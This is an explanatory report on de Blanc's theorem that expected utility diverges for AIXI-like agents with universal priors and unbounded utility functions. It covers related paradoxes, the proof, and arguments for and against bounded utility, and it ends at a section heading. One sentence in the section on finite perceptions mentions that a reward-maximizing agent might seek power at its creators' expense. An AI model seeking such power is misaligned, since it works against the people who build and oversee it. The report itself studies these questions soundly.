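# Peter de Blanc's "Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI"

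## Background: infinite sums of utility, universal priors and the 2007 result

In *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009), Peter de Blanc proved a theorem about idealized agents that always choose the course of action with the highest expected utility. The theorem applies if the agent gives a positive probability to every environment that a computer program could simulate, and if its utility is a computable function of its perceptions that is unbounded above or below. The expected utility of every course of action is then infinite or undefined, so the agent cannot use expected utility to choose between them.

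De Blanc was in Temple University's mathematics department and wrote the paper in association with the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The paper appeared on the preprint server arXiv on 31 July 2009, and de Blanc posted a revised version on 2 December. The revision changed a search procedure in the proof but not the theorem.

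### Sums without a total

Utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is for an agent. The expected utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A bet that yields 10 units of utility with probability 1/4 and 2 units with probability 3/4 has an expected utility of 2.5 + 1.5 = 4, so an agent that maximizes expected utility prefers it to a guaranteed 3 units. The sum always exists when there are finitely many outcomes, but it may not exist when there are infinitely many.

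The oldest example goes back to a letter Nicolaus Bernoulli wrote in 1713. In the modern form given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, a player flips a fair coin until it lands heads and receives 2^n units of utility if that takes n flips. The probability of needing exactly n flips is 2^−n, so each possible outcome contributes 2^−n × 2^n = 1 to the expected utility, and the sum 1 + 1 + 1 + … grows without bound. Every prize is finite, and the player wins 4 units or less three times out of four.

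If only one option had infinite expected utility, an agent could simply take it, but expected utility can't rank two such options. Mark Colyvan's Petrograd game, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also discusses, pays one unit more than the St. Petersburg game however the coin falls. Petrograd is plainly the better game, but both have infinite expected utility, so comparing those values gives a tie. Alan Hájek and Michael Smithson observed that any positive chance of playing the St. Petersburg game, however small, also has infinite expected utility. A one-in-a-billion chance of playing therefore counts for as much as playing for certain, and if an agent can never rule out such a game, whatever it does, all its options will have infinite expected utility.

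Negative utilities allow a less obvious kind of failure. Suppose outcome n has probability 2^−n and utility (−2)^n/n. The products are (−1)^n/n, and the sum runs

−1 + 1/2 − 1/3 + 1/4 − …

which approaches −ln 2, or about −0.69. But nothing in the definition of expected utility fixes the order of addition. The LessWrong post *Unconditionally Convergent Expected Utility* takes one negative term and then four positive ones, over and over:

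−1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/6 + 1/8 − 1/3 + …

Every term of the original series appears here exactly once, but the total is now 0. This is possible because the positive terms alone add up to infinity and the negative terms alone to minus infinity, so taking terms of one sign more often shifts the running total in that direction. Such a series is called conditionally convergent, meaning that it has a finite total in a given order but the absolute values of its terms add up to infinity. Bernhard Riemann proved that any such series can be reordered to give any total.

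Harris Nover and Hájek based the Pasadena game on the same series with the signs reversed, and asked the reader to imagine its payoffs written on a stack of cards. If someone drops the cards and picks them up in another order, the calculated value changes even though the game is the same. One could perhaps insist on the order in which the coin flips happen, but an agent that is unsure which world it lives in has no such order. Its hypotheses do not occur one after another, and the order of a list of computer programs depends on the programming language. In probability theory, the expected value is therefore undefined whenever the positive and negative parts are both infinite.

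In this report, *divergence* means that a sum either grows without limit or has no definite total. If every option's expected utility is +∞, all the options tie, even in pairs like Petrograd and St. Petersburg where one is clearly better. If every option's expected utility is undefined, there are no numbers to compare.

### Every computable environment

A function is computable if some program, given any input, stops after finitely many steps with the right output. Some programs never stop, such as one that counts upward until it finds a number larger than its own successor. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can separate the programs that halt from those that never do, so anyone who wants to list all the computable functions has to list all programs, including those that don't halt. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) face the same problem in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial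 Intelligence*, where they start from the fact that no algorithm can filter out the hypotheses that at some point stop making predictions.

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described a method of prediction that considers every program that could have produced the data so far and gives more weight to the simpler ones. The usual measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, K, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces an object. A string of a million zeros has a very low K, because a one-line program prints it. A record of a million coin flips almost always has a K of about a million, because the program has to spell out the whole record. Solomonoff's universal prior, in the form relevant here, gives each hypothesis a weight of 2^−K, so every extra bit of complexity halves the weight.

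K does not measure the size of a program's output. A few lines of code can specify a number with more digits than there are atoms in the observable universe, and the prior penalizes only the length of the code.

K is uncomputable, because confirming that a program is the shortest requires knowing what every shorter program eventually does. But a lower bound on the weight 2^−K is easy to get, because any program that produces the object has a length L of at least K, so 2^−L is at most 2^−K. De Blanc's theorems require only such a bound. They apply to any *Solomonoff-like* prior, meaning one that gives every computable environment a positive probability and for which a program can calculate, from a description of the environment, a positive lower bound on that probability. As an example, de Blanc numbers all programs, gives the i-th a weight of 2^−i, discards those that do not compute a function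 defined everywhere, and rescales the rest. No program could determine which ones to discard, but the prior still qualifies because only the lower bound has to be computable.

The agent that de Blanc had in mind was AIXI. Marcus Hutter introduced the model in 2000, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, by joining Solomonoff's prior to decision theory; de Blanc cites a later presentation, Hutter (2003), *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*. Agent and environment take turns. In each cycle the agent outputs an action and the environment returns a perception, which has two parts, an ordinary observation and a numerical reward. The environment is a function that gives the next perception from the agent's actions so far. A policy is a rule that picks the agent's next action from its past actions and perceptions. Once a policy p and an environment q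 are fixed, the whole history follows, and with it a total reward V(p, q). The agent does not know q, so it scores each policy by a weighted sum,

expected reward of p = Σ w(q) · V(p, q),

where the sum runs over the environments that would have produced exactly the perceptions received so far, and the weights w(q) add up to 1. AIXI takes its weights from the universal prior and follows the policy with the highest score. (Hutter's rewards stay within fixed limits, which keeps this particular sum finite.)

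AIXI is uncomputable, so nobody can build it, but it remains a standard reference point. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes it as the upper bound on Shane Legg and Hutter's formal measure of intelligence, which averages an agent's expected reward over all computable environments, giving simpler ones more weight.

### The one-step result of 2007

People were discussing the combination of a simplicity prior with very large stakes before de Blanc published on it. In *Pascal's Mugging*, a blog post of 19 October, Singularity Institute co-founder Yudkowsky (2007) imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to kill an astronomically large but finite number of simulated people. Because the threat is short to state, its prior probability is far greater than one divided by that number. Yudkowsky worried more generally that the utility of a program "can grow much faster than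 its prior probability shrinks". He also mentioned a conversation with de Blanc, Nick Hay and Marcello Herreshoff about a variant of the problem in the summer of 2006.

The mugger's threat is a single enormous term in the expected-utility sum. De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, studied the whole sum for an agent that acts once. The environment is an unknown function h from natural numbers to natural numbers. It is like a box with a display and a button for every natural number, where pressing button k makes the display show h(k). The agent has pressed finitely many buttons, knows what each of them showed, and is now considering a button k that it has never pressed.

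Its hypotheses include every computable function that agrees with the results so far. Each of these has a positive probability, with a computable lower bound of the kind described above. The utility function U assigns a real number to whatever appears on the display. The expected utility of pressing k is then

EU(k) = Σ p(f) · U(f(k)),

where f runs over the hypotheses and p(f) is the probability of f. De Blanc proved that this series does not converge if the absolute value of U stays above that of some unbounded computable function. Infinitely many of its terms have an absolute value of at least 1, which de Blanc showed with the help of a function that outgrows every computable one. It follows that a computable utility function has convergent expected utilities if and only if it is bounded. The "if" half is easy. When U never leaves the range from −M to M, the absolute values of the terms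 add up to at most M, because the probabilities add up to at most 1, and a series of that kind has the same total in every order.

For example, let U(n) = n, and suppose the agent has pressed three buttons and seen a 5 each time. The hypothesis "always 5" is short, so it gets a lot of weight. But "5 on those three buttons and 10^100 on all the others" is only a little longer, and so is the same hypothesis with 10^(10^100) in place of 10^100. Pressing more buttons does not remove the difficulty, because for any finite record and every huge number, there are programs that fit the record and return that number at an untested button k.

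Making utility grow slowly does not help either. Daniel Bernoulli proposed in 1738 that the utility of money grows only as its logarithm, which gives the original St. Petersburg game a finite value when its prizes are in money. Karl Menger later pointed out that the paradox returns if the prizes rise fast enough to compensate. In de Blanc's setting, the hypotheses already include functions whose outputs are large enough to offset the slow growth of the logarithm, the logarithm of the logarithm, or any other computable unbounded utility function.

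De Blanc's abstract slightly overstates the result by calling the expected utility of "any input" undefined. The theorem concerns only untested inputs; a button the agent has already pressed has a known result with finite utility. With U(n) = n, no term of the series is negative, so the sum is +∞, which cannot be used to rank buttons but is not undefined in the way the Pasadena game's expected utility is. The 2009 paper makes this distinction in its theorem.

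The box with buttons leaves out most of what makes AIXI an agent. Button k shows the same number whatever the agent pressed before, whereas an environment in Hutter's sense can respond to the entire sequence of actions. Because the agent evaluates only one press, the model has no policies and can't represent a plan such as exploring for a while and then acting on what the agent has learned. Utility in the 2007 paper also depends on one number on a display, while AIXI's depends on the rewards in its whole history. The old theorem can't be extended to AIXI by assigning a number to every policy and every history, because if the interaction never ends, a history is an infinite sequence of perceptions, and there are more infinite sequences than natural numbers. A program that halts can read only a finite part of such a sequence, so "computable utility function" needs a new definition before anyone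 can state the theorem for an agent like AIXI.

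## The 2009 theorem and how its proof works

In the 2009 paper de Blanc replaced the box of buttons with Hutter's cycle of actions and perceptions. The action yₙ and the perception xₙ of cycle n are both natural numbers, which rules out little, since any digital image or text is a string of bits and so corresponds to a number. For an environment Q, this means that

xₙ = Q(y₁, …, yₙ).

One simple environment returns the number of times the agent has chosen action 1, so the actions 1, 0, 1 produce the perceptions 1, 1, 2. Every environment is deterministic, so the agent is uncertain only about which one it faces. A probability distribution P over environments represents that uncertainty.

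A policy p and an environment Q together determine an infinite sequence of perceptions, W(p, Q), and the utility function U assigns a real number to every such sequence. The agent judges p by its expected utility given the history so far. If P covers only computable environments, this is

EU(p) = Σ P(q | history) · U(W(p, q)),

where the sum runs over the environments q. If P also covers uncomputable environments, they contribute a further term.

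Utility here depends only on perceptions. De Blanc thought this might be the paper's most questionable assumption, and compared it to supposing that people care about their perceptions of their family and friends instead of the family and friends themselves.

### What the theorem assumes

The agent's prior has to be Solomonoff-like. To state the computable lower bound exactly, number all programs φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on, including those that sometimes run forever. There must be a computable function ρ that takes a program's number and returns a fraction, such that

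0 < ρ(i) ≤ P(φᵢ)

whenever φᵢ really is an environment. For all other programs ρ may return anything. In de Blanc's sample prior ρ(i) is 2^−i. Rescaling the weights so that they add up to 1 only raises them, so 2^−i remains a valid lower bound.

For utility functions on infinite sequences, de Blanc needed a new definition of computability. He calls U computable if two programs can read longer and longer initial stretches of a sequence and return a lower and an upper limit on its utility, with both limits converging on the true value. His theorem needs only part of this. U is *computably unbounded from above* if there is a program, U_L, with two properties:

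- If U_L returns an integer for a finite string of perceptions, every infinite sequence that begins with that string has at least that much utility.
- For every integer m, there is some string for which U_L returns a number greater than m.

U_L may run forever on some strings, and no upper limit has to be supplied. U is computably unbounded from below if −U is computably unbounded from above. Any computable utility function with no upper limit is computably unbounded from above, and so are some uncomputable ones. For example, let every perception be 0 or 1, and let utility be the number of 0s before the first 1, or zero if no 1 ever comes. The string 0001 guarantees a utility of 3, and a longer run of 0s followed by a 1 guarantees more. But this function isn't computable in de Blanc's sense, because an agent that has seen only 0s can never put a finite upper limit on its utility.

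That example works with just two possible perceptions, but a fully computable utility function with no upper limit needs infinitely many. When the set of perceptions is finite, every computable utility function is continuous, meaning that a long enough initial part of the perception sequence determines utility as precisely as one likes, and every continuous utility function is bounded. Wyeth and Hutter, who extend AIXI to general utility functions, use a finite set of perceptions and require utility to be continuous, so their utility functions are bounded.

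### The theorem and its two corollaries

Theorem 1 applies at any point in an agent's history. If U is computably unbounded from above on the sequences that continue that history, the expected utility of every policy is either +∞ or undefined. Corollary 1 applies the theorem to −U. If U is computably unbounded from below, the expected utility of every policy is either −∞ or undefined. Corollary 2 combines the two results. If U is computably unbounded in both directions, neither infinity is possible, so every expected utility is undefined.

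The abstract of de Blanc's paper therefore slightly overstates the result, as the 2007 abstract did. It says that any policy's expected utility is undefined if the utility function is unbounded, but only Corollary 2 guarantees this. If U is unbounded above but bounded below, the negative terms have a finite sum and every policy's expected utility is +∞.

The theorem also depends on the condition about continuing the history. For example, if utility is just the first perception, the agent knows its utility after one cycle and the theorem no longer applies. No utility function can meet the condition after every possible history. If one did, we could extend the history with a string that guarantees a utility above 1, then with another that guarantees more than 2, and so on forever. The resulting sequence would have a utility above every number, which is impossible because U assigns only real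 numbers. The condition must therefore fail after some histories, but this does little to help an agent that has to choose a policy before any of them has occurred.

### The proof

De Blanc proves the theorem by finding infinitely many environments that each contribute at least 1 to the sum. He begins with a program, H, that takes a number m and searches for a string of perceptions that begins with the agent's history and for which U_L returns at least m. H goes through all pairs (t, i) and runs U_L on string i for t steps, so that it can't get stuck on a string for which U_L runs forever. Every string eventually gets as many steps as it needs, and at least one string meets the condition, so the search always ends.

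De Blanc's first version, from July 2009, had a bug at this point. Its search ran every string for one step before running any for a second, and since there are infinitely many strings, it never reached the second step. The December version puts the pairs in a single list with Georg Cantor's pairing function, which gives each pair of natural numbers its own position.

The proof next uses a function that grows too fast for any program to calculate. If all programs that take and return natural numbers are numbered in a list, B(n) is the largest output that any program up to number n gives on input 0, leaving out those that never halt. De Blanc's 2007 paper compares a similar function to the Busy Beaver numbers, which Tibor Radó introduced in 1962. *Striking new Beeping Busy Beaver champion* (Aaronson, 2021) describes a version in which the nth number is the longest time that a simple computer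 with n internal states can run before halting, if it starts with a blank tape. The fifth number is 47,176,870. The sixth is unknown, but the record in BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* is a tower of exponents, 10^10^10^…, whose height is a second such tower. The height of the second tower is a third tower, made of about eight tens.

De Blanc proves that for every computable function f, B(n) is greater than f(n) for infinitely many n. Suppose this were false for some f. Then, for some constant c, f(n) + c would be greater than B(n) for every n. By Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem, a program can use its own number in its calculations, so there is a program, with some number m, that outputs f(m) + c. But B(m) is the largest output of any program up to number m, so B(m) is at least f(m) + c, which contradicts the assumption.

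The proof combines H and B into a family of environments. For each k, let G(k) be the environment that runs program k on input 0, passes the output to H, and then produces the perceptions in the string that H finds. After the string ends, G(k) repeats one arbitrary perception forever. It ignores the agent's actions. If program k outputs m, the agent's utility in G(k) is at least m under every policy. If program k never halts, G(k) never produces a perception and doesn't count as an environment. In both cases, the code for G(k) is easy to write because it is a fixed template with k inserted.

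De Blanc assumes that G is computable, which is true if φ numbers the programs of an ordinary programming language. The assumption could fail for a contrived numbering. For instance, if every program's number had to encode the size of its first perception, ρ could penalize large perceptions directly.

The last step compares utility with probability. Let R(j) be the largest value of 1/ρ(G(k)) for any k up to j, rounded up. This is a computable function of j, so B(j) is at least R(j) for infinitely many j. For each such j, take the program up to number j that has the output B(j), and let E be the environment built from it. Then

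U(W(p, E)) ≥ B(j) ≥ R(j) ≥ 1/P(E) ≥ 1/P(E | history).

Multiplying the first and last expressions by P(E | history) gives

P(E | history) · U(W(p, E)) ≥ 1.

B(j) grows without limit and each environment has a finite utility, so these must be infinitely many different environments. The positive terms of the sum therefore add up to infinity. The expected utility is either +∞ or undefined, depending on the negative terms.

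The definition of R has a small gap. It divides by ρ(G(k)) for every k up to j, but ρ(G(k)) may be zero when G(k) is not an environment. No program can identify all such k, so the definition cannot leave them out. But a program can check whether a fraction is positive, so replacing every zero or negative value of ρ with 1 fixes the problem. The values for actual environments stay the same, and the rest of the proof still holds.

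### Why evidence does not help

The last inequality in the chain, 1/P(E) ≥ 1/P(E | history), accounts for the agent's experience. Every environment in the family reproduces the history exactly, so by Bayes' rule its probability given the history is its prior probability divided by the prior probability of the history. That divisor is at most 1, so conditioning on the history cannot lower the environment's probability.

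A longer history makes these environments more complicated, because their code has to contain the whole record. *The trouble with unbounded utility functions (work in progress)*, an informal version of the argument, shows why this added complexity doesn't make expected utility converge. Its hypothesis is a program that contains all past observations and then simulates f(m) long and happy lives, where f is an extremely fast-growing function. The record takes up a huge but fixed number of bits, C, and m takes up about log₂ m more, so the prior probability is about 2^(−C)/m. More evidence makes C larger, but that only multiplies every term by the same constant, and the sum of f(m)/m is still infinite.

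A 2011 LessWrong post, *A simple counterexample to deBlanc 2007?*, underestimates the set of hypotheses. In its example, the ith hypothesis has a probability of 3/4^i and a utility of at most 2^i, so the expected utility is at most 3 even though utility has no upper limit. The arithmetic is right, but a commenter pointed out that the hypotheses can't be chosen freely. The theorem requires them to include every computable function that fits the data, and some of those have outputs that grow faster than any computable function of their position in the list.

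The environments in the proof disregard the agent's actions, so they contribute the same amount to every policy's expected utility. This leaves open whether the agent could compare two policies by ignoring what they have in common. De Blanc doesn't discuss this, but a small change to his construction makes the comparison undefined too. Suppose one policy's next action is a and the other's is b. Some environments produce H's string only after a, and an unremarkable sequence after b, while others do the reverse. The difference in expected utility between the policies is then a sum with infinitely many terms above 1 and infinitely many below −1, so it is undefined.

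### An example, and why slower-growing utility does not help

Suppose the agent has not yet acted, its utility is its first perception read as a number, and its prior is the universal prior. One hypothesis is that the first perception will be 10^(10^10), which is a 1 followed by ten billion zeros, and that every later one will be 0. About 100 bits are enough to write this hypothesis as a program in a compact language. BusyBeaverWiki's *Lambda Calculus* lists the largest known outputs of very short programs in one such language, including a 35-bit program that produces 3^(3^3). Replacing 3 with 10 in that program gives a 70-bit program that produces 10^(10^10), which leaves about 30 bits for turning the number into a perception.

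A 100-bit hypothesis has a prior probability of at least 2^−100, or about 8 × 10^−31. Its contribution to the expected utility is therefore more than

10^(10^10) × 10^−31 = 10^9,999,999,969.

This single term is finite, but there is always a larger term further on, because slightly longer programs can produce far larger numbers. Tromp (2026), in *The Largest Number Representable in 64 Bits*, describes Busy Beaver functions as "like an inverse of the Kolmogorov Complexity". Such a function takes a program length and gives the largest output that a program of that length can produce. Each extra bit only halves a hypothesis's weight, while the largest possible output grows faster than any computable function of the number of bits.

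De Blanc's sample prior assigns much smaller weights, because it depends on a program's number rather than its length. There are about 2^100 programs of up to 100 bits, so a 100-bit program could have a weight of only about 2^(−2^100). Even 10^(10^10) multiplied by this weight is almost zero. But Tromp gives a 49-bit program whose output is greater than Graham's number, which is too large to write even as a tower of exponents. A 100-bit hypothesis with that output as the first perception still contributes far more than 1.

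If the utility function is instead log log x₁ (with base-10 logarithms, and set to zero when x₁ is below 10), a first perception of 10^(10^10) has a utility of only 10, and its contribution under the universal prior falls to about 8 × 10^−30. The change works for this hypothesis, but it barely reduces Graham's number, because taking a logarithm twice removes only two levels from a tower of exponents.

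In general, reaching a utility of m under the new function requires a first perception of 10^(10^m). The code that calculates 10^(10^m) from m has a fixed length, so any program that outputs m can be made to output 10^(10^m) by adding a fixed number of bits. Those bits divide the probability by a constant, which is too little to offset the growth of B. The same is true of any other computable function that slows utility down without limiting it, because a fixed-length program can search for a perception at which the slowed utility reaches m. Only an uncomputable function could rise slowly enough to offset B and still have no upper limit.

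## The case for bounded utility, and why Hutter's AIXI already has it

The last of de Blanc's four remedies, which he thought may be the simplest, is a bounded utility function. The argument for the one-step case still works. If utility stays between −M and M, the absolute values of the terms add up to at most M, so the sum converges for every policy, history and prior. Utility must be bounded below as well as above, because de Blanc's first corollary applies to a utility function that is computably unbounded from below, even if it is bounded above.

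### How Hutter limits AIXI's total reward

AIXI satisfies most of the theorem's assumptions. Its rewards are part of its perceptions, so its total reward is a utility function determined by its perceptions. Its universal prior is Solomonoff-like. Only a limit on total reward keeps AIXI from meeting the remaining assumption, that utility is computably unbounded, in which case it could not use expected reward to choose a policy.

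In his original 2000 paper, Hutter gave the agent a finite lifetime and suggested simple sets of perceptions, such as all strings of length 2^16. There are finitely many such strings, so the rewards they contain, which he called credits, have a largest value, though he stated no general limit on rewards. He thought it would be optimal to let perceptions and actions range over all the natural numbers, but left open whether a best action would then exist. De Blanc's theorem answers part of this question. If a reward can be any natural number, every policy's expected total reward is infinite, even if the agent's lifetime is only one cycle.

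In the later presentation that de Blanc cites, Hutter explicitly makes three assumptions to avoid problems of convergence and existence: the sets of perceptions and actions are finite, every reward lies between 0 and a fixed maximum r_max, and the agent counts rewards only up to some final cycle m. The total reward is then at most m · r_max. This bound ensures convergence even if the final cycle is extremely distant (Hutter mentions 2^(2^16) as a possible choice).

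Other versions of AIXI have no final cycle. Instead, they multiply the reward in cycle t by a discount factor γₜ that shrinks over time. Wyeth and Hutter take their formula from Jan Leike's 2016 thesis and require the factors to have a finite sum. Their set of perceptions is finite, so rewards again have a largest value, and the discounted total is bounded.

### What discounting can and cannot do

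Suppose every reward lies between 0 and 1 and the discount factor in cycle t is 2^−t. The total discounted reward is then at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1, so its expected value always converges.

Without the discount factors, the same rewards can add up to infinity. One environment gives a reward of 1 in every cycle, whatever the agent does. This environment has positive probability, so every policy has an infinite expected total reward. In de Blanc's theorem, by contrast, no single environment has infinite utility.

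If the discount factors stay the same but rewards can be any natural number, then for every m, some environment gives a reward of m in the first cycle and nothing afterwards, for a discounted total of m/2. Halving every utility doesn't make the sum converge, and neither does waiting. After 1,000 cycles, the next reward is multiplied by 2^−1001, but this factor is the same for every hypothesis.

In the comments on *A simple counterexample to deBlanc 2007?*, one participant wrote that the 2009 paper assumes no time discounting and "could be seen as an argument for time discounting". Another replied that cutting off the infinite tail of the future would not help, since the stakes within our own galaxy are already gigantic. Discounting is indeed not enough, but the more direct reason is that the diverging sum runs over hypotheses rather than over time. De Blanc's utility function takes the whole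 sequence of perceptions as its input, so it can already include any time discounting.

Discounting can handle rewards that grow over time, but only if the reward in each cycle has a fixed maximum. For example, if the reward in cycle t is at most 2^t, discount factors of 4^−t keep the discounted total at or below 1. Expected utility converges because this total is bounded.

Choosing the discount factors is itself a problem. If an agent survives each cycle with probability γ, discounting cycle t by γ^t makes sense, but Hutter objected that this introduces an arbitrary time scale of about 1/(1 − γ) cycles. He preferred factors of 2^−K(t), where K(t) is the Kolmogorov complexity of t. These factors have a finite sum, but some very distant cycles have short descriptions and so keep a relatively large weight. As a result, the agent's effective horizon grows faster than any computable function.

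### Why a finite set of perceptions makes a difference

A camera with a fixed resolution can produce only finitely many different images. For an agent with sensors like this, every computable utility function is bounded.

To see why, let every perception be 0 or 1, and suppose that U is computable but has no upper bound. If utility had an upper bound over the sequences that begin with 0 and another over those that begin with 1, the larger of the two would be an upper bound for all sequences. So utility must remain unbounded above after at least one first perception. Choose that perception, then choose a second one in the same way, and so on forever. This gives an infinite sequence s such that utility has no upper bound over the continuations of any finite prefix of s. But U(s) is a real number, and de Blanc's definition requires a program whose upper bounds converge to it. After some finite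 prefix of s, that program must return a finite upper bound, which holds for every continuation. This contradicts the choice of s, so U must have an upper bound. The same argument shows that U has a lower bound.

The argument uses only the continuity of U. It works for any finite set of perceptions but fails for an infinite one. For example, if utility is the first perception, read as a natural number, then utility is bounded once the first perception is fixed, but no single bound holds for all first perceptions.

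With finitely many perceptions, then, the theorem can apply only to discontinuous utility functions. One example from the previous section is the function that counts the 0s before the first 1 and equals zero if no 1 ever comes. The sequence 000… has a utility of zero, but a sequence with a million 0s followed by a 1 has a utility of a million. Giving 000… any other finite utility would still leave the function discontinuous. Such preferences aren't especially strange, since if a 1 means that the agent has shut down, the function measures how long the agent lasts.

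Wyeth and Hutter generalized AIXI from rewards to any continuous utility function with non-negative values. They did this partly for safety, because an agent that maximizes an external reward signal might seek power at its creators' expense, whatever rewards the creators chose. Their utility functions depend on the agent's actions as well as its perceptions. These functions can also score finite histories, because some of AIXI's hypotheses stop making predictions, which one can interpret as the agent's death. The set of actions is finite too, so these continuous utility functions are all bounded and expected utility converges. Wyeth and Hutter do not cite de Blanc, so this connection is an inference from their definitions. They require continuity for a different reason, to guarantee that a best policy exists.

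### Finite expected utility without a best policy

Wyeth and Hutter give an example in which this guarantee fails. An agent can wait or act at each step, and only its first act earns a reward, which is 1 − 1/t at step t, with no discounting. Acting at step 10 earns 0.9 and acting at step 100 earns 0.99, so it is always better to act one step later. But an agent that waits forever gets nothing. Every policy has a finite expected utility between 0 and 1, but no policy is optimal.

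Hutter had described a similar problem in an example about lazy immortal agents. An agent that works for s days in a row can then take s² days of holiday, and it gets a reward of 1 for each day of holiday. If it lives for 110 days, its best plan is to work for 10 days and rest for 100. A longer life justifies a longer period of work, so an immortal agent that reasons the same way works forever and gets no reward. Hutter pointed out that maximizing the average reward per cycle doesn't solve the problem, because the agent could waste any finite number of cycles without lowering its long-run average.

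These failures are milder than divergence. In Wyeth and Hutter's example, the agent can still rank acting at step 1,000 above acting at step 10, and determine that no policy could improve on step 1,000 by more than 0.001. An agent whose policies all have infinite or undefined expected utility can't make either comparison.

### Arguments that preferences should be bounded

The results so far show that bounded utility is convenient, but not that a rational agent must have it. One argument for the stronger claim comes from the axioms for rational preference that Leonard Savage published in 1954. An agent that satisfies all seven axioms acts as if it were maximizing the expected value of a utility function under some probability distribution. Peter Fishburn later proved that this utility function must be bounded.

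The seventh axiom implies that if an agent prefers gamble A to every outcome gamble B could have, it must not prefer B to A. Let B be the St. Petersburg game, and let A be a separate round of the same game with a fee of one unit of utility. If the agent values the game above every finite prize, it prefers A to every prize B could give, so it must not prefer B to A. But B is the same game without the fee, so an agent that minds losing a unit prefers B. A bounded utility function avoids this conflict because some possible prizes are better than the game itself.

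An agent could reject the seventh axiom and keep the other six, but those six justify expected utility only for gambles with finitely many outcomes. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem, which takes probabilities as given and allows unbounded utility, has the same limit. Neither result would then justify ranking the agent's policies by an infinite sum like de Blanc's.

Christiano (2022), in *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities*, reached a similar conclusion without assuming a utility function at all. The argument starts from a baseline outcome X₀ and an endless list of outcomes X₁, X₂, X₄, X₈ and so on, each more than twice as good as the one before. This means that the agent prefers a 50% chance of X₂, with X₀ otherwise, to X₁ for certain, and likewise for every later pair. It also prefers a 50% chance of X₁ to X₀. Now consider the lottery

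X∞ = 1/2 X₀ + 1/4 X₁ + 1/8 X₂ + 1/16 X₄ + …

in which the fractions are probabilities. The same lottery can also take the form

X∞ = 1/2 (1/2 X₀ + 1/2 X₁) + 1/4 (1/2 X₀ + 1/2 X₂) + 1/8 (1/2 X₀ + 1/2 X₄) + …

The agent prefers each bracket in the second line to the outcome with the same weight in the first line. Under a dominance principle, improving every part of a lottery improves the whole lottery, so the agent must prefer X∞ to itself, which is impossible.

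The problem gets worse if outcomes can be arbitrarily bad as well as arbitrarily good. Suppose that a lottery has outcomes worth 1, −3, 9, −27 and so on, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. The terms of the expected-utility sum are then

0.5, −0.75, 1.125, −1.6875, …

If we pair the first term with the second and the third with the fourth, every pair is negative, so the lottery seems worse than getting nothing. If we leave the first term alone and pair the second with the third, every group is positive, so it seems better than getting nothing. Christiano's proof gets this contradiction from the weaker principle that if every lottery in a mixture is better than some outcome, the mixture is too.

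Christiano considered bounded utility the easiest solution, but added that unboundedness is a fact about a person's preferences, and the person may not be free to reject it. For such people, Christiano suggested no longer using probabilities to represent uncertainty. In a later addition to the post, Christiano was more open to giving up dominance.

Unlike de Blanc's theorem, this argument needs no particular prior and no assumptions about computability, but it assumes that the agent has preferences about lotteries like X∞. A comment on Christiano's post shows that AIXI must consider such lotteries, even if nobody will ever face one. Given any computable, unbounded utility function, a program can pick a number at random and then search for an outcome with at least that much utility. If it picks 2^n with probability 2^−n, the agent is playing a St. Petersburg game. AIXI's prior includes environments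 that involve chance, so it gives this game a positive probability. The game's expected utility is infinite, so this one hypothesis makes the positive part of AIXI's total expected utility infinite, whereas de Blanc's proof needs infinitely many hypotheses.

### Objections to a bound

Many people think that saving a life is worth the same however many other lives there are. If so, value has no upper limit. A bounded utility function can come close to this view for ordinary numbers. For instance, if the utility of n happy lives is n/(n + 10^15), the second eight billion lives add almost exactly as much as the first eight billion, and every further life adds something.

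The difference shows up at larger scales. If 10^20 happy lives already exist, one more adds about a ten-billionth as much utility as the first did, even if all the others are in distant galaxies that the agent cannot affect. Utility reaches 0.99 at about 10^17 lives, and the agent would refuse to trade that many lives for a 98% chance of any larger number and a 2% chance of none.

One reply is that "utility" has two meanings. It can measure how good an outcome is, and in that sense every life may be equally good. It can also describe which risks an agent will take to get more of that good. This distinction makes the bounded view consistent, but anyone who would accept the gamble will still think the agent is too cautious. Unbounded utility has the opposite problem, since an agent that values every life equally would give up 10^17 lives for a one-in-a-billion chance of 10^27 lives.

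People also object that any bound is arbitrary. This objection is partly mistaken, because the units of utility have no meaning of their own. Multiplying every utility by 1,000 multiplies the bound by 1,000 and changes no decisions, so one can always set the limits at 0 and 1. But ratios of utility differences do have meaning, and the number 10^15 in the example determines how soon further lives begin to count for less. Neither de Blanc's theorem nor Savage's axioms help to choose that number. Hutter has a similar worry about discount factors, because an agent's designer has to decide how much the distant future should count.

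Finally, a bound may be too high to prevent tiny probabilities from dominating decisions. Suppose saving one life is worth 1 unit and the best possible outcome is worth M units. The universal prior gives a 100-bit hypothesis a probability of at least 2^−100. If that hypothesis predicts the best outcome, it adds less expected utility than saving one life only when M is below about 10^30. With a higher bound, an agent could still choose to act on a stranger's extravagant promises over helping a person in plain need.

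A participant in the discussion of Christiano's post replied that large but bounded utilities should lead to fairly normal behavior. If an enormous payoff is possible, an agent's best chance of getting it is probably to keep its options open and learn more about its situation, rather than obey a stranger who promises it. This is plausible, but the bound doesn't guarantee that this policy would score highest.

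A bound on utility limits how much unlikely hypotheses can matter. If utility lies between 0 and M, ignoring hypotheses with a total probability of ε changes the expected utility of any policy by at most εM. If M is 10^30 lives, an agent that wants to be accurate to within one life can ignore hypotheses whose probabilities add up to 10^−30 or less. Without a bound, ignoring hypotheses could change the expected utility by any amount, however small their total probability.

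## The case for keeping utility unbounded and changing something else

Some people will reject a bound on utility because they value every life equally. Hájek makes the more general objection that what people should value isn't a question of rationality. Besides a bound, de Blanc briefly suggests three other changes: a smaller set of hypotheses, an uncomputable utility function, or a utility function that depends on more than perceptions. A fourth option, which he doesn't mention, is to compare policies by the difference in utility between them instead of by their separate totals.

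### Fewer hypotheses, or different probabilities

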